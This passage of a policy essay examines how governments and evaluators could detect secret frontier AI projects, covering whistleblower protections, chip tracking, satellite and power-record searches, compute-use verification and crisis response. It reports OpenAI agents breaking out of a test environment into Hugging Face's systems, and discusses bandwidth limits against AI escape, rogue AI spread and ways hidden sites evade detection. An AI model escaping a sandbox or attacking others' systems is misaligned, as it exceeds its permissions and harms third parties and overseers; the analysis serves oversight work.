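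On 29 September 2026, President Trump and the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed a White House accord on what Trump called self-policing (Associated Press, *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*, 2026). The accord provides for internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee at each company, but it is voluntary and nobody can enforce it in court. In the four-month case, it would set no deadline for telling anyone outside the company about the model. An auditor might find out early but report only to the board.

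Evaluators who work inside a company can learn of a model much sooner. In September, Anthropic's Dario Amodei committed his company to hosting outside evaluators, and OpenAI's Sam Altman promised the same, as the news agency ANI reported in *Sam Altman, Elon Musk endorse Dario Amodei's suggestion to slow pace of AI development* (2026). METR's assessment of Anthropic used such access to reveal the three unreleased models and the change of pace, which no state report would have disclosed.

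A Planned Obsolescence blog post by a METR staff member describes how much harder the work is from outside. For an earlier report on the risk of losing control of AI, METR sent written questions to Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and OpenAI. It had to show that each question was relevant to that risk, so it could not simply ask a company for a detailed description of its training process. Lawyers and communications staff reviewed the answers. A friend of the author compared the process to checking a building's security without blueprints, by asking the owner whether any doors might be unlocked.

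Evaluators with inside access still faced limits on what they could share. In METR's first embedded exercise, one employee spent three weeks at a company and could not tell even his manager how it was going. For months, only a small group at METR could discuss everything the companies had shared for the report. When a wider group saw the material, its members raised considerations that the small group had missed.

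For a planner, the most important term in an embedded evaluator's contract is whom the evaluator may tell. If the company controls every disclosure, the evaluator must keep the secret too. A contract could let evaluators report a model's existence and rough abilities to a named public authority without the company's permission, while the company keeps control over technical details. It should also prevent the company from ending the visit as soon as an evaluator finds something alarming. A law would be better still, because a company can withdraw a pledge when it matters most.

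### Staff who report

Kwon and Casper point out that employees may be the only reliable source of information about a violation. California's law has the most detailed protections for AI staff now in force. It bars developers from punishing or silencing a "covered employee" who reports a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk, or a breach of the law, to the attorney general, a federal authority or a superior. Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal channel for reports, give the employee who made a report monthly updates, and tell their directors about the reports every quarter. If an employee sues and shows that reporting contributed to a dismissal, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed the person anyway.

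The definition of a covered employee includes only those responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. An engineer who noticed that a secret model was doing most of the research might not qualify, and a contractor who installed the chips would not. California's general whistleblower law protects other employees who report a breach of the law, but keeping a powerful model secret is not necessarily a breach. The AI-specific protections do not cover disclosures to the press.

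Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026) reports that the Illinois law also protects whistleblowers and creates confidential channels for them. New York's AI law has no such section, so staff there must rely on general employment law. The federal whistleblower bill would protect AI staff in every state, but it will lapse in January unless Congress passes it first. The EU's AI Act applies the general whistleblower directive of 2019 to breaches of the Act. That directive covers contractors and former staff, and sometimes protects people who go public, for example when the authorities have failed to act on an earlier report.

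Protecting whistleblowers helps less when few people know the secret. In the earlier model of leaks, 50 insiders who each leak at a rate of 0.1% a year have a 98% chance of keeping a secret for four months. Each person's rate would have to be about 4% a year, 40 times as high, for an even chance that at least one reports in that time. If only ten of the 50 dared to speak because the law covered only them, the rate for each would have to be about 19%. Planners should therefore extend protection to everyone who could notice a project, including contractors and suppliers, and should not rely on staff as the only check.

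Disclosure is harder to require for classified work. All three state laws exclude risks from "lawful activity of the federal government", and California's does not apply where it strictly conflicts with a federal contract. The New York and Illinois definitions of a person cover only nongovernmental bodies, so a government laboratory would not count as a developer. An employee who took classified details to a state attorney general could face prosecution under federal law, even if the state had promised protection. The European directive also leaves national rules on classified information in place.

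Reporting to a federal authority does not help if the federal government is running the project. AI Futures Project expects the White House to help suppress or discredit a whistleblower in that situation. Staff on a classified project would need a lawful way to report to people with the right clearance who do not answer to the president. The congressional intelligence committees are the obvious choice, and intelligence employees and contractors can already reach them through an inspector general. But members of the committees may know little about AI, so they would need technical advisers with security clearances before the first report arrived.

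Protecting employees who report a hidden model is not enough, because officials also have to believe them. Suppose an official thinks there is a 2% chance that a company is hiding a much stronger model. An anonymous claim that is twice as likely to arrive if the company is hiding one than if it isn't raises this to only about 4%. A set of dated test logs that is 20 times as likely to exist if the company is hiding one raises the 2% to 29%. A second, independent piece of evidence as strong as the logs then raises it to 89%, but two employees who heard the same rumour would not count as independent sources.

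The most useful evidence is something the authority can check without trusting the employee. If a whistleblower gives a model's internal name, the date staff first used it and the titles of the relevant test reports, investigators know exactly which documents to demand. This would solve the problem with the Hawley–Blumenthal bill, under which officials have strong powers but may not know where to use them. Investigators could then compare the documents with the company's quarterly summary. A contradiction would be persuasive even to an official who could not judge how dangerous the model was.

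### Opening up the research

Some people would give the public much more information than these laws do. In *4 Ways to Advance Transparency in Frontier AI Development* (2024), Daniel Kokotajlo and the policy analyst Dean Ball proposed that companies disclose important new abilities while models are still in development, the goals they train models to follow, and their arguments that the models are safe. They also called for whistleblower protection.

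Kokotajlo's 2025 post for AI Futures Project makes more specific proposals. Chief executives would first state publicly that building AGI in secret would be unsafe and unethical, and promise not to do it. Once a company's models reached an agreed score on certain tests, the company would publish its best internal results on every ability of interest. At least 10,000 outside researchers would get monitored access to every model the company was still using internally. The company would also keep an up-to-date safety case, a document explaining why it believes its systems do not endanger the public, and let staff criticise the safety case online without permission. In the four-month case, the public could see the new model's scores near the beginning, and outside researchers could test the model while the company was using it.

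Giving 10,000 researchers access creates a risk that they will distill the model. If all of them conspired, each would need to send only about 15,000 messages to match the 151 million that Alibaba allegedly exchanged with Claude. A ring of 100 would need to send about 1.5 million each, or roughly 17,000 a day for three months, and monitoring should catch them. The risk looks manageable if the company limits each person's use of the model and verifies their identity. Researchers could still pass on what they learned about the model's abilities, but most of that would already be in the published scores.

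Trade secrets are a stronger objection to some disclosures than to others. A competitor can learn from a test score how well a model performs, but little about how the company trained it, while a good safety case may have to describe the training. Kwon and Casper accept that companies have legitimate secrets and could lose them through public-records laws or a breach of a regulator's computers. But they argue that regulators in banking, nuclear power and pharmaceuticals already check sensitive information in confidence. An AI regulator would need secure facilities and expert staff to do the same, and it would become an attractive target for spies.

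The most radical proposal is total research transparency, which is part of Plan A, AI Futures Project's scheme for the United States and China to regulate frontier AI together. Roughly speaking, everyone could see anything that an AI researcher at any company could see, including training code and plans for new models, and could run any experiment that those researchers could run. Model weights would stay off limits, even to the researchers, and customers' data would stay private.

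The Planned Obsolescence post supports the idea because nobody yet knows which facts about a training process will turn out to matter. Outside scientists could look for dangers they had not thought of in advance, and argue about them openly from the first day. Enforcement would also be easier. Once people agreed that a practice was dangerous, they could check the code to see whether a company was using it, and researchers at rival companies would have the skill and the motive to do so. Developers would also find it much harder to train a system to be secretly loyal to them.

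The author concedes that governments would have to force some of the world's most powerful companies to give up most of their intellectual property, and that America would lose much of its lead over China. The American government is unlikely to accept this unless it thinks the alternative is worse. Companies might also invest less in research that competitors could copy the same day, although some people would welcome that under an agreement meant to slow development. The author expects governments to settle for outside auditing, and is especially keen on embedded evaluators.

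Full transparency would also be dangerous if one party cheated. A country that ran a second laboratory on undeclared chips could study everything its rivals were doing and apply it there, while the rivals saw only its declared work.

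## Finding hidden computing capacity

A country that broke an openness agreement by running a secret second laboratory would need chips for it. Its researchers could keep quiet and its algorithms would fit on a disk, but the chips would have to be made in a factory, housed in a building and powered constantly, and governments can search for signs of all three. These searches work far better on large sites than on small ones, so planners first have to decide what size of hidden site would be dangerous.

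### How many chips matter

Epoch AI estimated in 2025 that xAI's Grok 4 took about 5 × 10^26 operations to train. An H100 can perform about 10^15 operations a second. If a training run uses 40% of that capacity, a site with 100,000 H100-equivalents would perform 4 × 10^19 operations a second and take about five months to match Grok 4's training compute. A site with 500,000 would take about a month.

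The smaller site would draw about 130 megawatts (MW), though estimates vary. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026), a study for the Existential Risk Observatory, estimates that 10,000 H100-equivalents draw about 10 MW, which implies 100 MW for 100,000. *Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?* (Teague, Rajmohan and Muehlhaeuser, 2026) estimates about 150 MW because it includes the other equipment in the servers and the network between them.

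Chips are easier to count than anything else a secret project needs, because so few companies can make them. According to Koopmanschap and Barten, the Taiwanese company TSMC makes almost all of the most advanced processors and does most of the specialised packaging that AI chips need. Three firms make the high-bandwidth memory, and one Dutch company, ASML, makes the lithography machines that print the finest circuits. Inspectors at a handful of factories could therefore see nearly every new AI chip before anyone could hide it.

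*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) recommends putting more effort into tracking chips than into searching for secret data centres. Data centres are numerous and easy to mistake for other buildings, and several small ones can work together as one large one. If chips are recorded by serial number when they leave the factory, inspectors can tell that some are missing even before they find the building that holds them.

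### From the factory to the owner

Chip accounting compares the number of chips made with the number that known owners hold. It needs records from manufacturers and buyers but no access to the country that may be hiding chips. Koopmanschap and Barten report that Epoch AI has traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the companies that own them. Epoch attributes 1.12 million of the other 4.5 million to China without naming the owner. The remaining 3.36 million belong to smaller known companies and unknown owners.

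Koopmanschap and Barten think investigators could trace many of these too, which would leave on the order of a million chips unaccounted for. They use this figure as a rough upper limit on the size of the largest hidden cluster. A million chips as fast as the H100, all in one place, could repeat Grok 4's training in two weeks. The untraced chips are much more likely to be spread among many owners, most of whom have never published what they bought. The figure is a guess about how much further tracing would achieve, so planners shouldn't treat it as a measurement.

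A chip's location may also be unknown when its owner is known. Epoch AI has identified the buildings that house about 15% of the chips, or some three million, though it looked only for the largest sites. Even a 1% error in the production total would amount to 200,000 chips, twice as many as the site in the example needs.

Tracking chips is easier if it starts early. Once every new chip goes to a registered location, searchers only have to find the chips that were already missing. In AI Futures Project's Plan A scenario, the world has about 200 million H100-equivalents at the start of 2029. A million chips that went missing before tracking began would then be about 0.5% of the total, and they would be ageing. A government that began tracking in 2029 would have ten times as many chips to trace as one that began early.

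Monitoring chips as they leave the factory requires the cooperation of every country with a relevant factory. China makes some AI chips itself, and outsiders would need its permission to monitor them. Koopmanschap and Barten think a secret factory for frontier chips is infeasible today because it would have to be so large and complex. If less advanced chips became good enough for dangerous work, a secret factory would be easier to build, though it would still be easier to find than the data centres it supplied.

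### What smuggling shows about the gaps

American export controls have already tested how well governments can track chips. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates, with 90% confidence, that smugglers brought between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents into China through the end of 2025. The median estimate, 660,000, is about 3% of the world's AI compute and a third of China's.

Epoch AI estimated the number of AI chips smuggled into China in two ways. It first added up the chips reported in indictments and the press as diverted from legitimate supply chains, which came to nearly 300,000 H100-equivalents. After adjusting this total down for false or exaggerated claims and up for undetected cases, it got a median of 530,000. It then multiplied the number of sellers in China's grey market by the number of chips each might sell in a year, which gave a median of 700,000. The rough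 agreement is reassuring, but both methods rely heavily on press reports, so both could miss a type of smuggling that journalists never see.

The largest uncertainty is the share of smuggling that is detected. Epoch AI assumed a median of 25%, with a range from 10% to 80%, based partly on detection rates for tax evasion and corporate fraud. Given the same evidence, a 10% detection rate would imply eight times as many smuggled chips as an 80% rate.

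Smuggling shows that hundreds of thousands of chips can cross a border against the wishes of the country that designed them. But smuggled chips would not necessarily be hidden from a treaty's other parties, since many of these chips may be in ordinary commercial data centres that the Chinese government could declare at any time.

### Asking a chip where it is

A location check could show that a tracked chip has moved. Scher and Thiergart describe a method in which servers at known places send a chip a message and time its reply. Signals in optical fibre travel about 200 kilometres per millisecond, so a chip that replies within ten milliseconds can be at most 1,000 kilometres away by cable. An owner could delay the reply to make the chip seem further away, but could not make the signal travel faster. Several servers can narrow the location to a region without revealing the address, which may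 make the check more acceptable to owners.

Location checks work on a single chip and don't require a site visit, but the chip needs a network connection and either the right hardware or a second processor attached to it. Each chip signs its replies with a secret key, so anyone who extracted the key could have another device reply from the approved location. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a treaty proposal, says the security of current chips would probably not withstand an attack by a state. Location checks are therefore more useful against smugglers than against governments.

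When a chip never replies, investigators learn that it may be missing but not where it went. Some chips stop replying because they have broken, and somebody would have to inspect those.

### Looking from above

Satellites can find a data centre without anyone's permission. The most useful sign is its cooling equipment, because nearly all the electricity that chips use turns into heat. A site with 10,000 H100-equivalents fits in about 2,000 square metres but needs cooling towers or large water-cooled chillers. Koopmanschap and Barten point out that only 3% of American commercial buildings below about 18,500 square metres have a cooling tower, compared with 43% of larger ones, so a small building with a row of towers stands out.

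The table combines their findings with the earlier calculation.

| H100-equivalents | Power | Time to match Grok 4's training | What is visible from outside | Chance of finding it if nobody is hiding it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 100–150 MW | 5 months | A very large cooling plant | Good |
| 10,000 | 10 MW | 4 years | Cooling towers or large chillers on a small building | Fairly good |
| 1,000 | 1 MW | 40 years | Air-cooled chillers like those of a hospital or supermarket | Poor |
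| 100 | 0.1 MW | 400 years | A 12-metre container with ordinary air conditioning | Very poor |

The limit of about 10,000 rests on one piece of open research. Joshua Clymer built a program that classifies satellite images of buildings, and it recognised every data centre above 10 MW in his sample. It missed all the smaller ones, but there were only four. The sample is also weak evidence about disguised sites. Koopmanschap and Barten acknowledge that intelligence agencies may do better. They conclude that hiding 100,000 H100-equivalents would be difficult, but that nobody can completely rule out a hidden site of that size.

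Aircraft and drones take sharper pictures and can photograph a building from the side. But their pictures still show only the outside, and a country can bar them from its airspace.

Infrared images show heat directly, but their usefulness depends on their resolution and on where the heat goes. Teague and colleagues studied an extreme case, a data centre on the seabed, and found that even one drawing 150 to 200 MW would usually warm the sea's surface by less than its natural variation. The standard satellites for measuring heat have a resolution of about 100 metres and cannot see through cloud. A newer commercial satellite has a resolution of 3.5 metres, but it lacks the pair of infrared channels needed to measure sea temperatures accurately.

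Construction is much easier to spot than operation. To build underwater, a developer would need a ship that can lay heavy power cables. Teague and colleagues estimate that only 20 to 30 such ships exist, and monitors could track them by their radio transponders or by radar. Repairs would attract attention too. When Meta trained one of its Llama 3 models on 16,384 H100s, it had 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days, about one every three hours. Staff would have to visit the site often or install a lot of spare equipment.

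Teague and colleagues consider underwater sites much less likely than underground ones or data centres disguised as ordinary industrial buildings. Satellite searches for all three have a serious weakness, because they can't detect construction that finished before the searches began. Agencies should therefore keep an archive of images from before an agreement, so that they can check when a suspicious building appeared.

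### Electricity records

Most offices and shops use much less electricity at night, but a data centre's demand is high and nearly constant. A utility could search its records for customers with this pattern. A data centre with 10,000 H100-equivalents would draw 10 MW, which any utility would notice.

But it might not know what the customer was doing, because smelters, paper mills and chip factories also run continuously. In the United States, officials have identified 137 cryptocurrency mines with a combined capacity of more than 10,000 MW, an average of 75 MW each. A 1 MW data centre looks like a large hospital or a refrigerated warehouse. Koopmanschap and Barten say a 0.1 MW one would be lost among millions of American businesses.

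Electricity records can complement satellite images, because a site that looks like an ordinary warehouse may use far more power than a warehouse normally would. But the utility has to share them, which is unlikely in a country whose government is running the project, and a site that generates its own power doesn't appear in them.

### Supplier and trade data

A hidden project also leaves traces in purchase orders, customs declarations and company registers, which investigators can often read without entering the country. C4ADS (2026), a research organisation that studies illicit networks, searched Chinese government records and found that universities and research institutes had bought at least 56 restricted Nvidia chips in about six months, for $1.7 million. It also used trade data to identify 50 shipments, worth about $13.4 million, that had reached Hong Kong and mainland China through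 Vietnam, India and Malaysia.

At the price the universities paid, roughly $30,000 a chip, those shipments would contain about 440 chips. The two finds total about 500 chips, less than a thousandth of the number that Epoch AI thinks smugglers brought in. C4ADS says its results almost certainly understate the smuggling, since it counted only chips that the documents mentioned by name. Public records are more useful for identifying smugglers' routes and intermediaries than for measuring the total number of chips.

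Comparing records can also expose a large discrepancy at a single company. Megaspeed, a Singaporean cloud provider, imported at least 136,000 Nvidia processors, according to press investigations cited by Epoch AI, but Nvidia catalogued only about 86,000 at Megaspeed's sites. Epoch AI estimates that the missing 50,000 have the computing power of about 111,000 H100s, because most were newer models. That is more than the hypothetical site in the example has. There may be an innocent explanation, and Epoch's model allows for the possibility that none were diverted. Still, the comparison revealed a gap as large as the computing power of a frontier data centre, and someone could then look for the chips.

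Purchases of electrical transformers, large chillers and network switches are worth watching too, since these goods, like chips, come from specialised suppliers. An order for all three at once is more informative than an order for one. The goods have many other uses, so the data would mostly help investigators choose which sites to examine.

### Inspections

An inspector inside a building can find a single chip. Scher and Thiergart think physical inspections could begin immediately, without new technology. Inspectors would visit declared data centres, count the chips and install cameras to check that none were removed. The owner would have to let foreigners into some of its most sensitive buildings.

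Routine inspections check only what a country has declared, which is how Iraq hid most of its nuclear programme from inspectors in the 1980s. An agreement would also need challenge inspections, in which inspectors can demand to visit any site they suspect. Six of the eight proposals that Koopmanschap and Barten reviewed include them. Inspectors would have to use other searches to decide where to go, since they could not inspect every warehouse in a large country.

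Inspectors should also give as little warning as possible. Chip smugglers who knew an inspection was coming have deceived inspectors, according to Gregory Allen's written testimony to the US House science committee.

### People and signals

A large data centre needs many people, some of whom have no reason to be loyal to the project. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* lists researchers, operators, cooling technicians and hardware vendors as possible sources of information. It recommends interviews, mostly to spot-check what a government has reported, and whistleblower programmes, which can give foreign inspectors information they could not get otherwise. Agencies could also do what Flyorov did in 1942 and look for researchers who have suddenly stopped publishing.

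Human sources are more likely to reveal a hidden site when more people know about it. At the leak rate used earlier, a secret known to 1,000 people will probably come out within a year, while one known to only 50 will probably last. Smaller sites need fewer staff, so human sources become less useful at about the same site sizes as satellites do. However, human sources require no new technology, and a single good one can reveal a site of any size.

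Intelligence agencies can also intercept communications, but when a training run takes place in one building, the heavy traffic between its chips stays inside. The little outside traffic, such as data downloads, looks ordinary, and a site cut off from outside networks has none. Agencies may learn more from the messages of suppliers and officials.

Sensors placed near a suspected site can detect vibration, sound or electromagnetic signals, but they are better at confirming a suspicion than at finding a site. Teague and colleagues calculate that a floating listening device would have to be within roughly 5 to 20 kilometres of a large underwater data centre, which usually means inside the other country's territorial waters. It would pick up a hum at twice the frequency of the electricity supply. Wind farms, pumping stations and ships' generators produce the same hum, so the agency would still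 need to investigate more closely.

### Combining the methods

No method is reliable alone, but several together can be. Suppose, for illustration, that each year satellites have a 30% chance of finding a certain kind of site, supplier data 40% and human sources 50%. If the methods are independent, the chance that all three miss it in a year is 0.7 × 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.21, so the chance that at least one finds it is 79%. After three years with the same chances, it would be 99%.

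The methods are unlikely to be fully independent. A small site has little cooling equipment, few suppliers and few staff, so it is hard to find with any of them. Suppose that 30% of possible sites are invisible to all three methods. For the average success rates across all sites to remain 30%, 40% and 50%, the rates for the visible sites must be about 43%, 57% and 71%. Together, the methods would find 93% of the visible sites, or 65% of all sites. Longer searches could raise the share of all sites found to at most 70%.

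In the worst case, human sources would find every site that satellites or supplier data could find. The three methods together would then have a 50% chance of finding a site, the same as human sources alone. An agency that wants to improve its chances should ask which sites all its methods would miss, and look for a method that fails for a different reason. Chip accounting is a good candidate because it doesn't depend on how small or well disguised the building is.

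False alarms also limit a search. Koopmanschap and Barten cite an estimate of 335 to 1,325 data centres worldwide above 10 MW, and 10,000 to 30,000 above 0.1 MW. If a method wrongly flagged 1% of those above 10 MW, investigators would have to check 3 to 13 sites, which is easy. With a 0.1 MW threshold, they would have to check 100 to 300, plus any wrongly flagged sites among the many other buildings that use as much power.

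Of the eight proposals that Koopmanschap and Barten compared, two had no measures for finding hidden sites. Most focused more on controlling chips that governments already know about. Koopmanschap and Barten warn that if nobody can find hidden sites, the system monitors only what countries choose to show.

### How much a state might hide

In July 2026, AI Futures Project estimated with 80% confidence that China could secretly divert enough compute to hold between 0.1% and 1.4% of the world's AI compute when an agreement like the one in Plan A began. If the world had 200 million H100-equivalents by then, this would be between 200,000 and 2.8 million. The central estimate was about 1.5 million before allowing for the chance of detection. The hidden project in the group's scenario has about 500,000.

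The estimate assumes that China starts diverting chips a year before the agreement and does it competently, and that the United States competently carries out the policies in Plan A. A diversion counts as successful if the United States gets no unambiguous evidence of it, so American officials might strongly suspect a project that the estimate treats as hidden. China could hide more if it started earlier or if American enforcement was poor. By Epoch AI's median estimate, smugglers have already taken about 3% of the world's compute to China, more than twice the top of the range, although much of that may not be hidden from anyone in China.

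Even a small share of the world's compute could be dangerous. In the scenario, a hidden project with 500,000 H100-equivalents would have only 0.25% of the total, but could repeat Grok 4's training in a month. AI Futures Project thinks the project would still fall far behind, because about half of the world's 200 million H100-equivalents would be used openly for AI research, 200 times as many as the project had. In the simple feedback model described earlier, each doubling of efficiency would take the project 200 times as long as it would take the open researchers, if the project had to do all the research itself.

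A hidden project would not have to do all of its own research, because it could copy what Plan A makes public. One critic asked why the project in the scenario takes more than a decade to achieve what an unrestricted company could do in about a year. AI Futures Project replied that algorithms, unlike chips, spread, so Plan A would get most of its progress from more compute and deliberately slow the search for better algorithms. This reply is sound only as long as that search can be slowed. Another critic imagined software as efficient as the human brain, which by some estimates performs about 10^15 operations a second, roughly what one H100 can do. A project would then need far fewer than hundreds of thousands of chips.

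Others think AI Futures Project worries too much. A government that feared AI enough to sign the agreement might not want a secret project, especially if it expected retaliation. One sceptic put the chance that spies would uncover such a project above 70%, and said its chips would probably wear out after about five years and be hard to replace. But each country could still gain an advantage by building a slightly more powerful system than the agreement allowed, even if both were afraid of going much further. AI Futures Project says its members had different intuitions about hidden projects and that substantial uncertainty remains.

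Some critics would prefer to limit the world's supply of chips instead of slowing research on algorithms. This would make chips easier to track, but it would also make any hidden stock more valuable. A cache of 100,000 H100-equivalents is 0.05% of a world stock of 200 million, but it would be 5% if an agreement reduced that stock to 2 million.

### Smaller sites and better algorithms

In distributed training, a project splits one training run across several sites that exchange updates over a network. Scher and Thiergart warn that sites with as few as about 5,000 chips each might together carry out a large run. Twenty such sites would provide 100,000 H100-equivalents. Each would draw about 5 MW, which is below the level at which Clymer's program could recognise a data centre.

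Spreading the project across 20 sites gives investigators more chances to find it. If each site had a 5% chance of being discovered in a year, independently of the others, the chance of at least one discovery would be 64%. At 1% each, it would be 18%. Finding one site could also lead investigators to the rest through shared suppliers or staff. The sites would have to send data to one another, and signals intelligence agencies could look for this traffic, although newer training methods need less of it.

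Better algorithms are a more lasting problem. Suppose again that the compute needed for a given result falls by two-thirds each year. A result that takes five months on 100,000 H100-equivalents today would take the same time on about 11,000 in two years and about 1,200 in four. After two years, the site would be close to the smallest size satellites can reliably find, and after four it would look much like a hospital. Faster chips make this worse, since the same compute fits into a smaller building.

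The most advanced systems would probably still need large sites, because the open projects would also use the better algorithms. But an agreement has to cover any system above its danger level, even one built with old methods. Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that as algorithms improve, finding hidden sites will be the first part of enforcement to fail, whereas tracking new chips and monitoring known ones depend much less on site size.

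*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* proposes a treaty that would require monitoring of any cluster larger than 16 H100s. Satellites can reliably find only clusters about 600 times that size or larger. Enforcing a rule for such small clusters would therefore depend on chip records, inspections and informants, and chips that disappeared before the rule took effect would be the hardest to bring under it.

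### Hidden uses of known data centres

In case (a), a company secretly uses a powerful model in known data centres. Even a perfect count of the world's chips would not reveal this. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025), a RAND working paper, therefore separates the search for hidden data centres from accounting for how known ones are used.

One approach is to keep accounts in chip-hours. Matching Grok 4's training takes about 350 million hours on an H100 chip. A company with a million H100-equivalents has 8.8 billion chip-hours a year, so a secret run of that size would use about 4% of its capacity. Its accounts would have to be accurate to within 4% to reveal the run, and more accurate if the company were larger or the run smaller.

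A verifier could check the accounts by rerunning a random sample of the recorded work. If 4% of the records were false and a rerun always exposed a false one, 100 checks would have a 98% chance of finding at least one, compared with 56% for 20 checks. Power meters could show whether chips that the company described as idle were working. The reruns would require computers that both sides trust, and Baker and colleagues list detecting records designed to fool such tests as an unsolved problem.

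They describe six ways to verify what AI chips are doing, each of which could eventually provide evidence without the others:

- security features built into the chips, which record their activity;
- devices that intercept the data passing between chips;
- sensors that measure physical quantities such as power use;
- whistleblower programmes;
- interviews with staff;
- national intelligence.

The last three could start soon because they need little new technology, but they depend on people talking. Baker and colleagues expect that a determined state could get around the technical methods until researchers develop them much further. Scher and Thiergart are optimistic about one device, a secure processor that sits beside an AI chip and can take snapshots of its memory. They think engineers could design and test a version in less than two years and then add it to existing chips. AI Futures Project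 expects the first equipment for Plan A to cost several billion dollars and add perhaps 0.1% to 1% to the price of each new data centre.

The devices might leak a company's secrets, and a device that can switch chips off would give great power to whoever controlled it. Baker and colleagues suggest having several parties approve any shutdown and limiting verification to projects that use thousands of chips for months.

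Some checks would also miss the activity that matters most in case (a). Scher and Thiergart favour limiting how much data can pass in and out of a group of chips, so that the group can answer text queries but cannot take part in a large training run. But an AI system that does research by reading papers, writing code and proposing experiments is mostly answering text queries. A company could run thousands of these systems under such a limit, and a verifier would have to look at the work itself to tell them from a customer service system.

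All of these checks need the company's cooperation or a law that compels it. METR had access to Anthropic's compute records during its assessment, so an embedded evaluator could begin simple chip-hour accounting without waiting for new hardware. The evaluator would still rely on the company's own records, but a large block of unexplained chip-hours would at least be a reason to ask what the chips had been used for.

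## Responding when a project comes to light

Unexplained chip-hours, a whistleblower's documents or a satellite picture of new cooling towers would only start a response. Someone would still have to take the warning seriously, find out whether it is true and decide what to do, perhaps within days. In the earlier example with r = 2, the ninth and tenth doublings together take less than three weeks. If the warning arrived as the ninth doubling began and a government took three weeks to decide which department was responsible, the software would by then be at least four times as efficient.

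### From the first warning to a public statement

Suppose an engineer at a large American developer tells a state attorney general that her company is using an unannounced model to do most of its research. She gives the model's internal name and the titles of two test reports. The table shows one way to divide the work of responding.

| Step | Who decides | What has to exist beforehand | Most likely error |
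|---|---|---|---|
| Receive the warning | The office that gets it | A federal contact on call, and legal permission to share the report | Delay |
| Verify the claim | Technical evaluators at CAISI | Staff with security clearances and a right to enter | False alarm, or missing evidence that the company has hidden |
| Secure the system against theft | The company, with help from security agencies | A plan for locking down the weights | The executive takes the system for its own use |
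| Pause or restrict it | The president or a cabinet member, with review by a court or congressional committee | A law that defines the power and when it expires | Acting too late, or on too little evidence |
| Tell other governments | The president | A channel that both sides have tested | A silence that rivals read as hostile |
| Tell the public | The president, or the committee if the government runs the project | A draft statement and a named spokesperson | Waiting for a leak |

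The victims of an AI system may notice that something is wrong before its developer does. In July 2026, OpenAI agents broke out of a test environment and into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July. Four days later, OpenAI found that its agents had probably carried it out, according to its *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026). The office that receives warnings should therefore be easy for both victims and developers' staff to reach.

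The engineer's details make verification much quicker, because evaluators can demand two named reports before anyone has time to alter them. But officials shouldn't wait for certainty before acting. In the earlier example, a set of dated test logs raised an official's belief in a hidden model from 2% to 29%. A two-week stop that would cost $2 billion, and would prevent $20 billion of expected harm if the claim were true, would be worth ordering at any probability above 10%. An official could reasonably order it at 29%, as long as the company could appeal and the order expired after two weeks unless renewed. Cheaper steps, such as requiring the company to keep all its records, already make sense at 2%.

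Securing the system has to come early because news of it will attract thieves. One method is to limit how fast data can leave the building. If the model's weights fill two terabytes, a thief with a one-gigabit connection could copy them in under five hours. At 10 kilobits a second, copying them would take 50 years. But that rate carries only about 1,250 characters of text per second, so the model could serve very few people outside. According to Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A*, a blog post by a contributor to the plan, Plan A would use such a limit to stop AI systems from escaping. Guards would also search people for storage drives.

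A government that steps in to protect an AI system can end up taking control of it. If a security agency moves the model's weights to a government laboratory, the executive branch gains the most powerful AI in the country, and few outsiders can see how officials use it. An order to guard the weights should not include permission to run the model, and someone outside the executive branch should keep a record of every copy.

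Officials can restrict a project without stopping it. Fist and colleagues propose setting thresholds in advance for when automated AI research is likely to pose severe risks. If a company crossed one, the government would give it incentives to move resources from the riskiest research into making automation safer or spreading existing AI.

Daniel Kokotajlo proposes a cruder rule in a July 2026 interview with 80,000 Hours, *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*. He would require frontier companies, which he thinks spend perhaps half their compute on research and training, to use 80% of their compute to serve customers. Officials could check this without much expertise. He calls the idea tentative and guesses that it might slow progress by 25% or 50%. In the simple feedback model, cutting the research share from 50% to 20% would make each doubling take 2.5 times as long.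 At r = 2, research would return to its old speed after about three more doublings, so the rule would delay an intelligence explosion but not prevent one.

Restricting one project also gives its rivals time to catch up. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* estimates that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in around six months. Kokotajlo replies that Chinese developers copy so much American work that slowing American companies is the most effective way to slow Chinese ones. Both could be right, because a Chinese company might catch up in six months and then progress more slowly with nobody left to copy.

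If a system has already copied itself across the internet, restricting its developer will not stop it. Vermeer, a researcher at RAND, studied how governments might counter a rogue AI that had spread worldwide. He concluded that existing technical tools were unlikely to work reliably, and that a country acting alone at short notice would run serious risks and probably achieve too little. He recommends that governments coordinate before a crisis and, above all, prevent such a spread. The difficulty of countering a spread is a strong reason to accept some false alarms at the earlier steps.

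Governments can share information about the project before they know everything, though they will be tempted to wait. In a short first message, they can tell other governments that the system exists, roughly what it can do and which activities have stopped, without revealing how the company trained it. The public needs much the same information, along with what nobody knows yet and when to expect the next statement. If officials stay silent, the public will hear only from the company and leakers.

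### What the law allows

American officials would have to rely on powers that Congress created for wars, foreign threats and trade. The EU has a power designed for AI models, but it mainly covers models on the market.

| Power | What it allows | Who decides | Weakness against a secret internal project |
|---|---|---|---|
| Defense Production Act | Demanding information; putting defence orders first; allocating materials and facilities | The president, who can delegate | No express power to stop research |
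| International Emergency Economic Powers Act | Blocking or restricting transactions with a foreign interest | The president, after declaring an emergency | The threat must come largely from abroad |
| Export controls | Requiring a licence before foreign nationals may use a technology | The Commerce Department | American staff can carry on |
| EU AI Act | Demanding information, testing a model, and restricting or recalling it | The European Commission | The power to restrict or recall a model is tied to the market |

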